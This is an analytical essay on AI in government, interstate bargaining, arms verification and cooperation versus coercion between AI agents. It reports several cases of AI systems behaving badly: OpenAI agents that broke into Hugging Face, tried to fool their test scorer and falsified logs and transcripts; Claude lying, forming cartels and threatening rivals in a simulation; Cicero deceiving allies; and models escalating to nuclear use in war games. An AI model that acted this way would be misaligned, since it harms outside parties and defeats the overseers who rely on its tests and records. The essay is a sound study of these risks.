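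VOI(ω, g, π) − C(u, d) − L(a, ω; Λ) > 0.

VOI is the value of the information the system provides. It depends on the task (ω), how well rules and monitoring govern the system's use (g), and how the developer designed it to behave (π). C is the time and effort needed to consult the system, which varies with the user (u) and the field (d). L is the expected loss that remains with people after the system produces its output (a). The accountability regime (Λ) is the set of rules that determines who bears that loss.

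Suppose an AI system advises a benefits office on claims. Its advice is worth $20 per claim and takes $5 of staff time to use. One claim in a hundred goes wrong, at a cost of $2,000, so the expected loss is $20 per claim. The net value per claim is $20 − $5 − $20 = −$5, so the office shouldn't use the system. If an audit costing $2 per claim catches half the errors before they do harm, the net value rises to $20 − $5 − $2 − $10 = $3, and the system is worth using. Codreanu writes g* for the lowest quality of governance at which the system can be worth using.

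Changing who pays for errors does not by itself reduce the loss. If a contract makes the supplier cover half of the loss, the office's total rises to 20 − 5 − 10 = 5, but the supplier now loses $10 per claim, so the two together are still $5 worse off than without the system. The contract does good only if it leads the supplier to reduce the errors. If the office can leave the whole loss with claimants, its total is 15, and it will use a system that does more harm than good.

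Something like this happened in Australia, where the government's Robodebt scheme used averaged annual income to calculate what welfare recipients supposedly owed and expected them to disprove the debts. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later refunded hundreds of millions of dollars. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it shows how a state can shift the burden of automated mistakes onto its citizens. It also shows that courts can shift the burden back, although in this case that took years.

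Codreanu's main example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a US court sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers bore the full risk and relied on the system anyway, presumably because they misjudged how likely it was to be wrong. Liability therefore works only if people know roughly how often a system fails. Codreanu says the total is still negative for many high-stakes uses, but does not measure the three terms and acknowledges that the framework needs testing. The inequality is most useful as a list of what an office should find out before it buys a system.

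### Too strong a state, or too weak

AI could also help states serve their citizens better. Bullock, Hammond and Krier consider what would happen if governments had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision. Officials would have far more mental labour for public problems, and representatives could learn much more about what their constituents want, perhaps by using the deliberation tools described earlier.

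Measured results from public services are scarcer and more modest. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a system that helped a tax department find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the flags, so its response was slow and inconsistent. This suggests that AI adds little to a state's capacity until the state reorganises its work. In an experiment with more than 750 management consultants, AI increased the number of tasks they completed by 12.2% and improved the quality of their work by over 40%, but made them worse at tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Officials might see similar gains, although a private consultancy is a very different workplace.

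Citizens don't necessarily control a more capable state. Bullock and colleagues use an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. If the state becomes too powerful, it turns into a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses society. If it is too weak to keep order or protect rights, the result is an "absent Leviathan".

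*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to place countries on these two scales over time. The United Kingdom and the United States end up inside the corridor, China and Iran left it after their revolutions as the state became dominant, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo remains weak on both scales. These placements closely match Acemoglu and Robinson's book, but the model probably learned from the book and discussions of it, so the match is not independent confirmation.

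AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government can control only what it can observe, and AI could let it follow its citizens' behaviour in far greater detail. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites research that found more self-censorship where governments had introduced AI surveillance. This is a correlation, and it may arise because repressive governments are quicker to buy such systems. Democracies can misuse surveillance too. Kasirzadeh notes that spyware has been used against opposition politicians and civil society groups in Greece and Poland.

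The opposite danger is that private groups gain abilities faster than the state does. Bullock and colleagues imagine organisations built around thousands of AI agents that outcompete older institutions, or that coordinate large numbers of people for harmful ends without their knowledge. A less dramatic version may have begun already. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) cites a report by LTO, a German legal news site, about social courts overloaded with AI-written submissions. As with job applications, the number of submissions can delay everyone's case, and a court that takes years to hear an appeal gives citizens little protection against a wrong decision.

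It is hard to judge how quickly governments should adopt AI. Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that criminals and other bad actors will outmanoeuvre a government that adopts AI too slowly, while one that adopts it too quickly could open the way to mass surveillance. Some measures should help with both dangers. Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an agency analyse data while revealing less about individuals, and institutions in which people keep real oversight of AI. With these, a tax office could look for fraud without building a file on every citizen's life, and a person who disputed the result could still appeal to an official with the power to change it.

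Such limits would be hard for one country to keep on its own. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries restrict AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least say. A government's willingness to protect that influence may therefore depend partly on the agreements it can reach with its rivals.

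## Can AI help states cooperate with one another?

Governments usually can't ask a court to enforce their agreements, as companies can, because no higher authority can make a powerful state keep its word. Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless justified the field of cooperative AI partly by pointing to problems that governments have to solve together, such as pandemics, climate change and arms control. How AI can help depends on why agreements between states fail.

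### Why states turn down bargains they would prefer

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. A therefore expects 60 − 15 = 45 from war, and B expects 40 − 15 = 25. Both would prefer to war any division that gives A between 45 and 75, such as 60 for A and 40 for B.

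Such a bargain can fail because of private information. Suppose B may have a secret weapon that would cut A's chance of winning to 0.4. With the weapon, B would expect 45 from war and A only 25. If A offers B 45, B accepts whether or not it has the weapon, and A keeps 55. If A offers 25, A keeps 75 if B has no weapon, but B goes to war if it has one. If A puts the chance of a weapon at one in five, the low offer gets A an average of 65 (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25), which is more than 55 but carries a one in five risk of war. B can't solve this by announcing that it has the weapon, because it would make the same claim if it had none. Demonstrating the weapon might help A find a defence against it.

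A bargain can also fail when neither side has secrets. Suppose A will have a new missile next year that raises its chance of winning to 0.9. Both sides still prefer the 60–40 division to a war today. But next year A will expect 90 − 15 = 75 from war and B will expect 10 − 15 = −5, so A could demand almost the whole territory and B would have to give in. A war now would give B 25, so unless B gains a lot from the territory in the meantime, it does better to attack at once, because A can't commit today to accepting 60 next year.

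### Translation and negotiation

Governments already employ interpreters, so translation software probably matters more to traders than to diplomats. In 2014 eBay introduced machine translation for buyers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, compared American sales to these buyers with sales to other countries and estimated that the system raised exports on the site by 10.9%.

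Newer evidence suggests a possible drawback of machine translation. In 2025, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found that translator jobs and employers' demand for foreign-language skills grew more slowly in parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. A country where fewer people speak a rival's language may understand that rival less well, even if software can translate every document.

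More trade can make peace easier to keep, because war would interrupt that trade. If each side lost 30 from a war instead of 15, A would expect only 90 − 30 = 60 from fighting once it had the missile. That is what it already gets under the 60–40 division, so it would gain nothing by attacking. A 10% increase in trade on one shopping site is far too small to have that effect, and even heavy trade between European states did not prevent war in 1914.

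AI could also advise negotiators, for example by searching for trades across many issues at once. In 2022 researchers at Meta tested a program called Cicero on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form alliances that nothing enforces. Over 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Peter Park and colleagues later found that it had deceived some of its allies. A skilled adviser may help a government get better terms, but B's problem in the example is that A's promise isn't binding, and better wording would not change that.

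### Catching a violation in time

Verification deals with the commitment problem more directly. Suppose A agrees not to build the missile. If B discovers a violation before the missile is ready, it goes to war at once and A gets 45. If B discovers it too late, A can take nearly all of the 100. Let q be the probability that B finds out in time. A has reason to keep the agreement if

60 ≥ 45q + 100(1 − q),

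which means that q must be at least 40/55, or about 0.73. AI could raise q by checking more satellite images, sensor readings and shipping records than human inspectors can, and by checking them sooner.

Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and colleagues built NET-VISA, a program that uses statistical reasoning to identify earthquakes and explosions in data from the sensor network that monitors the ban on nuclear tests. In tests around 2010, it missed roughly half as many events as the software then in use.

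False alarms matter too, since one that starts a war hurts both sides. Suppose a program checks images of 10,000 sites, ten of which show a violation. If it catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent sites, it will flag nine violations and about 100 innocent sites. The program can show inspectors where to look, but they still have to visit the sites, and governments often refuse access because inspectors might learn military secrets.

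### Rehearsing a climate treaty

In climate negotiations, each country gains if the others cut their emissions while it goes on polluting. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduces RICE-N, a simulation for testing treaty rules that might prevent such free-riding. It combines a climate model with an economic model of 27 regions. A reinforcement learning program for each region decides how much to save, trade and cut emissions.

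Under one set of rules, each region offers to cut its own emissions if another region cuts its emissions in return. If the other accepts, the simulation forces both to make at least the cuts they promised. Researchers can then compare what different treaties would achieve if countries kept them, but the simulation doesn't address how to get real countries to comply.

Researchers can also use such a model to study penalties. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members put tariffs on imports from non-members. If staying out saves a country 4 but the tariffs cost it 5, it will join out of self-interest. But members must be willing to impose the tariffs, which also raise prices for their own consumers.

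### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Simulations of military crises give less reason for optimism. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models, each time having copies of one model run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. Each turn, the countries chose from actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old, and the worst results came from one without the usual safety training.

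Later that year, Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and to language models simulating such teams. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario, but their responses agreed with the experts' in many respects.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy, tested newer models in much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side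 whose action had been replaced knew it was an accident.

The table shows the percentage of games in which each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times an accident had pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

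Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. The models had eight ways to concede, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and never chose any of them, even when losing.

### What the games say about real decisions

Reports of Payne's results differ on what happened in 95% of the games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that nuclear weapons were used, while King's College London, where Payne works, refers to threats of nuclear strikes. In Payne's section on escalation, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, a category that starts with alerts and posturing. The rates of actual use in the table are lower but still alarming.

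The design may also have encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, one of the two leaders was written to be tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that backing down would cause allies to defect. A model that played to win may have been following its instructions. Payne's study did not have people play the same games either, and he argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

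The lack of concessions is harder to explain by the design, because the models could have made a small one at any time. Leaders have made concessions in real crises. In 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and President Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A model that never suggested such a trade would be a poor adviser in a crisis, even if it predicted the other side's moves well.

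AI can affect how states deal with one another without controlling nuclear weapons. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI will mainly change how people think about escalation and bargaining. Organisers of military exercises already use models to play the enemy. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), ChatGPT played Russia against human participants in a dispute over a drilling platform near Svalbard. Officers who practise against an opponent that never concedes could come to expect that real opponents won't either. The organisers of that exercise did instruct the model to weigh the risk of escalation each turn, and a different prompt might produce a more flexible opponent.

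### Less time to reassure the other side

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of Payne's games without a deadline and in every game with one. The more aggressive play was also more successful, with its win rate rising from 0 to 75%. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

Faster weapons and decisions can create similar pressure between real states. In the example of the territory worth 100, if A and B are equally strong but whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.8, each expects 80 − 15 = 65 from striking first. A peaceful division would have to give each at least 65, or 130 in total, but the territory is worth only 100. If attacking first gave no advantage, each would expect 50 − 15 = 35 from war, and many divisions would satisfy both.

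Armies have a reason to use AI to make faster decisions, even if everyone would be safer without that speed. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendation.

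Even before AI, officials had little time to question a warning of attack. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles had been launched, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. He correctly judged it a false alarm. AI could give leaders more time by detecting an attack or analysing an alarm sooner, but this would help only if they used the extra minutes to check with the other side before responding.

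### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these dangers. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports.

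The planned US-China channel could help the two governments tell AI accidents from attacks. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If agents like these accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might think it was an attack. In Payne's games, models could not tell their opponents' accidents from deliberate moves. But a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so a warning needs supporting evidence. Logs may not be enough, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had tried to falsify theirs.

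Much of the work left on the channel is organisational. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in the same VOA report, says both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and probably assign technical staff to the work. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would run the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

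Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. The new understanding is broader but vaguer than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which was that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

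TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The problem is partly technical. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a commander thought about a machine's recommendation or approved it within two seconds. Records from inside the command system might show this, but they would also reveal how the army fights.

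Other obstacles come from the rivalry itself. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US security official, says in VOA's report on the channel that America leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. As in the missile example, each side has reason to fear what the other will demand if it pulls ahead, and neither can convincingly promise to demand nothing.

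Their economic agreements are also short-term. In November, China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting certain critical minerals to the US by only two months, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The wider trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. But Trump and Xi expected to meet in December for the fourth time in a year, which gives each some reason to keep the promises he makes in the meantime.

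The US and Chinese governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). By early December, neither side appeared to have announced any results. Their armed forces had held two sets of talks that month on preventing accidents and communicating in a crisis. They were also working on a memorandum on accident prevention, but *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) attributes its slow progress to disagreement within the US administration.

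## When does better cooperation harm others?

Two governments that learn to work together may use that ability against a third. Dafoe and colleagues warn in their 2020 report that cooperation can hurt people outside the group, that the skills behind it are also useful for making threats, and that cooperation often depends on punishment and rivalry.

### Two villages and a dam

Suppose three villages share a river. The two upstream could build a dam for 12, which would bring each of them water worth 10. Neither would build it alone, because it would pay 12 for a benefit of 10. If they trust each other to split the cost, each pays 6 and gains 4. But the village downstream loses 20 because of the dam, so the three villages together are 12 worse off than if the upstream two had not cooperated.

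Bringing the third village into the bargain solves only part of the problem. The third village could pay each of the others 5 to leave the river alone, which is more than the 4 each would gain from the dam. It would then lose 10 instead of 20, but it would be paying for water it used to get free. A legal right to the water would protect it better. The upstream villages would have to pay 20 in compensation for a dam that earns them 8 in total, so they would not build it.

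Dafoe and colleagues give the example of criminals who use cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on hidden websites to trade with one another. Cooperation can also harm others by replacing useful competition, as when students share exam answers or sellers' pricing programs keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues add that existing laws may not cover some forms of collusion between AI systems.

### Promises and threats

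Coercion means getting something from others through threats or force. Knowing what another party needs helps an agent propose a fair deal, but it also shows where a threat would hurt most. Likewise, anything that makes an agent's promises believable can also make its threats believable.

Suppose the dam's water were worth only 5 to each upstream village. Each would lose 1 by building it, so the downstream village could safely ignore a threat to build it. But if the upstream villages could make a binding commitment to build it unless they received 3 each, the threat would be credible, and the downstream village would do better to pay 6 than to lose 20.

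In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found that one training method could produce both exploitation and cooperation. They trained copies of a small language model to play repeated games. Ordinary learners adjusted their play after each series of rounds to raise their own scores. A "shaper" was trained over several series, so it could learn how its moves influenced what the other player learned.

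In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round. A shaper paired with an ordinary learner earned 3.96 and left the other player with 0.10. In the Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, adding a shaper raised both players' average from 1.30 to 3.96. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, the other player earned 2.86, even though its own payoffs stayed the same. The shaper's effect on its partner therefore depended on its goal and on the game. These games had only two moves and no conversation, so the scores are weak evidence of how far a current agent could exploit another.

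### Punishment and rivalry

Removing every coercive ability from AI agents would also remove some of what makes cooperation work, such as the penalties in the traders' guild and the contract. Dafoe and colleagues describe a legal contract as a way for each party to agree in advance to be punished if it breaks its word.

*Coercive Cooperation* applies a similar idea to rival states. It proposes pressuring an adversary towards an outcome that benefits both states when distrust or military habits stand in the way. But a state could also claim that an outcome benefits both when it benefits only itself, so its rival would have reason to doubt the claim.

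Rivalry between teams can also lead their members to cooperate, because a team that works together well is more likely to win. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that competition between groups drove much of the growth of cooperation in nature and human history. Agents trained in competing teams might therefore learn to cooperate, but they could also learn to threaten and deceive.

Something similar happened when Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by hostile agents, according to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026). In a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to the combination of that training and business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8.

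### Do gains in coercion cancel out?

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part, and they expect these benefits often to outweigh the harm to outsiders when the skill is widespread. They compare coercive skill to chess, where two players who train equally hard gain little advantage over each other. With cooperative skill, one person's gains add to another's, and people have reason to teach it because they benefit from better partners.

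The chess comparison holds only when both sides improve equally. Suppose two firms divide 100 in proportion to their skill at making threats, x and y, so that the first gets

100 × x/(x + y).

Suppose two parties divide 100 units in proportion to their skill. With a skill of 10 each, both get 50. If both double their skill, they still get 50 each, but if only the first does, it gets about 67 and the other about 33. AI agents are unlikely to improve equally for everyone, since people with a weaker model in Anthropic's trial market got worse prices and hardly noticed.

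Equal gains can still be wasteful, for example when both sides of a deal pay for stronger agents. Threats can also fail, and the side that made them must then either back down or do damage. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, the models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them.

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that their argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive abilities, they rely on deterrence and point out that the world has not seen more destruction since nuclear weapons arrived. But deterrence requires each side to be able to strike back, and false alarms like the one in 1983 could still have ended in disaster.

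AI might also give one state such a large lead that its rivals could no longer deter it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use such a lead to crush them. The country could make sacrifices that a state planning to attack would avoid, or take steps in advance to make an attack difficult or impossible. Smaller actors could face a similar imbalance. Hammond and colleagues warn that if AI improves cyberattacks faster than defences, coercion could require fewer resources and become more common and harder to detect.

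Cooperative skill doesn't always spread. Members of a cartel gain by teaching one another to cooperate, but they have no reason to help their customers organise. Dafoe and colleagues cite the growth from single cells to organisms and from tribes to states as evidence that large cooperative groups tend to win out over small parasitic ones. But states often grew by conquest, so their survival doesn't show that the people they conquered benefited.

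### Which groups organise first?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups often organise more easily than large ones, even when the large group has more at stake. Suppose a tariff would bring five manufacturers $1 million each and cost a million customers $10 each. The customers would lose twice as much in total as the manufacturers gained. But a manufacturer could sensibly spend $100,000 lobbying for the tariff, while no customer would have reason to give up an afternoon to oppose it.

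AI could help the customers more than the manufacturers, because the cost of organising is a bigger obstacle for the customers. An agent might explain the tariff to its user and draft an objection for a few cents. But one objection hardly changes the outcome, so each customer would prefer to leave the work to others. Agents could offer pledges that take effect only once 500,000 people have signed. This removes the risk of contributing in vain, but customers would still be tempted to let others sign. Somebody would also have to build a system that hundreds of thousands of people trust, whereas the five manufacturers only need to watch each other.

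A small group's advantage matters most when the group already holds power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how officials in a government or an AI company might gain exclusive access to systems that excel at strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks. They could also build systems that are secretly loyal to them but still pass security tests. Forethought recommends auditing systems for secret loyalties, sharing the most advanced systems with several parties, and having governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

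These measures would help ensure that gains are widely shared, which is the condition in Dafoe and colleagues' hypothesis. But courts, journalists and auditors need access to evidence as well as good models, because even a very capable AI system can't read documents that a ministry refuses to release.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were cooperating without authorisation when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how they cooperated. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart during a test of their hacking skills, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. More than half of these agents joined the attack.

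Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked. The agents divided up the work, shared what they found and developed signals for stopping or vetoing an action. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that others could learn from.

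In a contribution game, researchers would count such a sacrifice as cooperation. Here it helped the agents attack an outside company and undermine a test that people needed to be able to trust. Hammond and colleagues' definition of collusion also covers agents whose interests already align, if people don't want them to cooperate. At least one agent judged the plan malicious and refused to take part, according to a copy of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong.

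The incident also shows how much outside investigators can depend on AI and on the company they are investigating. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They couldn't have done the work by hand, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. The researchers needed OpenAI's permission to investigate, and OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

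The case is poor evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. As Anderson points out, OpenAI had turned off its monitoring systems for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

Anderson draws four lessons from this and other recent incidents:

- Agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together, so developers need to test groups as well.
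- Copies of one model may all go wrong in the same situation. A different model should therefore monitor them, ideally one from another family.
- Groups of rogue agents may tend to have ambitious goals, because an agent with a modest goal is less likely to need help.
- Training that reduces one danger may increase another.

The evidence for the claim about ambitious goals is weak, since the agents in July kept to the modest goal of passing their test. The trade-off in training has better support. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. Training them to stick to their own tasks might reduce this deference but could lead to conflict. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents with conflicting instructions for the same software project sabotaged each other's work.

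### Measuring coercion

Developers can't easily limit coercive skill without a way to measure it separately from cooperative skill. The Cooperative AI Foundation has granted 639,830 Swedish kronor for 2025–2026 to a project on this led by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University. The foundation notes that some abilities behind coercion, such as making commitments credible, are also essential for cooperation. The project aims to find practical measures of these abilities and model the risks at different levels of skill.

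*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which Hatz also co-authored, reports an experiment comparing coercion with other kinds of influence. One agent asked another to approve something that broke the rules, such as software with a security flaw. The researchers told the first agent to use honest persuasion, deception or coercion, and gave it tools for imposing penalties when they told it to coerce. The table shows how much each instruction raised the approval rate, in percentage points.

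| Instruction | All runs | Runs where the agent followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31 | 36 |
| Persuade | 19 | 18 |
| Coerce | 6 | 15 |

Coercion had much less effect across all runs, largely because some agents refused to use it. The figures may overstate all three effects because agents trying to influence a reviewer could continue after the reviewer refused, while the comparison runs ended with the first decision.

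The experiment also shows that these methods are hard to separate. False claims appeared in 57% of the runs meant to test honest persuasion and in 42% of those meant to test coercion. Threats almost always came with arguments, and reviewers who approved a request never gave the threat as their reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have persuaded these reviewers, or that they gave them a respectable excuse for giving in. Reviewers who rejected a request after a threat named the coercion 80% of the time. Yet deception often worked, so an agent that resists open threats may still be easy to fool.

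Coercion could also leave both sides worse off. When two agents negotiated a meeting time, the one told to coerce got its preferred time in 54% of runs, but about 45% ended with no meeting. These negotiations had fewer turns than the others in the experiment, so the true failure rate may be lower.

### Favouring cooperation over coercion

One possible remedy is differential development, which means advancing the abilities that help cooperation more than they help coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest several candidates, including trusted mediators and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed. They also suspect that joint commitments, such as contracts, favour cooperation more than commitments one party makes alone, since a party can refuse to sign a bad contract but can't refuse to receive a threat.

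This distinction protects only the people who sign. The two upstream villages could still build their dam under a voluntary contract. Developers would therefore also need to consider who can see an agreement between agents, and whether outsiders can object before it takes effect.

Another approach is to assume that agents will face threats and make those threats less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal designed to attract the threat. The agent then cares as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she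 wants. If the threat fails and she carries it out, Bob's business is not harmed.

The researchers tested ways of giving language models such a goal in 101 invented scenarios. Their most reliable method overall used three separate steps. A model first checks whether a threat is aimed at the surrogate goal. If it is, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat that the surrogate threat replaces. It then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The method worked far better than telling a model to adopt the goal, and had fewer side effects than training the goal into the model.

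A surrogate goal works only if Alice believes Bob's agent has it. In this version, she has no particular reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead, because both threats cost her the same and are equally likely to succeed. Bob could make his agent resist the harmful threat more firmly, but if Alice didn't notice and made it anyway, the agent might refuse a demand Bob would rather have met. Even when the method works, Bob may still have to leave the market. It reduces the damage from failed threats but not Alice's gains from successful ones.

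## Can simulated societies predict the effects of AI?

Researchers have tested surrogate goals only in invented scenarios, and trying them in a real market could hurt people before anyone noticed a flaw. One proposal is therefore to test an AI system, or a new rule, in an artificial society first. The usual reason, given in *AI Agents Are Not (Yet) a Panacea for Social Simulation* (2026), is that experiments on real people can be expensive, slow or unethical.

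Some of these simulations, such as *CoopEval* and Magentic Marketplace, test the same kind of software agents that companies release. In others, such as the nuclear crisis games, the agents stand in for people, so the results also depend on how well the agents imitate people.

Social scientists have built artificial societies since the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling used one to study segregation. Each agent in such a model follows a few simple rules, and the researcher watches what the group does. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg point out that a model can show that certain rules are enough to produce a pattern, but something else may have produced it in the real world. Schelling's agents separated because of their preferences about neighbours, whereas American cities also had banks that refused to lend in Black neighbourhoods.

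### Unfamiliar partners

Programs that train together may learn to cooperate only with each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 test scenarios to detect this. The programs first train in a small game world. The test then puts them in the same world with players they have never met. It scores only the programs under test, which *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the focal population.

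In one of Melting Pot's simulated worlds, players eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. A program that leaves the cleaning to others gets plenty of apples only if its partners do the work, so its score with familiar partners is a poor guide to how it will do with new ones. The players are figures on a grid that learn from rewards and can't talk. Melting Pot tests a program's social skills in these simple conditions and doesn't try to predict how people would respond to the program.

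### Characters and a game master

Concordia, an open-source platform from Google DeepMind, is closer to ordinary life. Language models play characters who describe in words what they want to do. A game master, as in a tabletop role-playing game, decides what happens and tells each character what it can observe.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a contest held in 2024. It had five settings:

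- Contestants on a reality show play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and talk between rounds.
- Friends choose a pub to meet in, although each has a favourite and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- Merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and the elders must also satisfy their own villagers.

If enough workers strike, the boss raises wages for everyone, so each worker would rather leave the striking to others. The organisers tested agents in two ways. In one, a team's agent played most of the characters, to test whether their cooperation would survive when a few others followed a different strategy, such as stubbornness. In the other, the team's agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others behaved.

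All 25 teams had to build on the same small language model, Gemma 2, so none could win by using a better one. The teams practised on published scenarios, but the organisers also judged their agents on 14 scenarios they had withheld. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline the organisers called the rational agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

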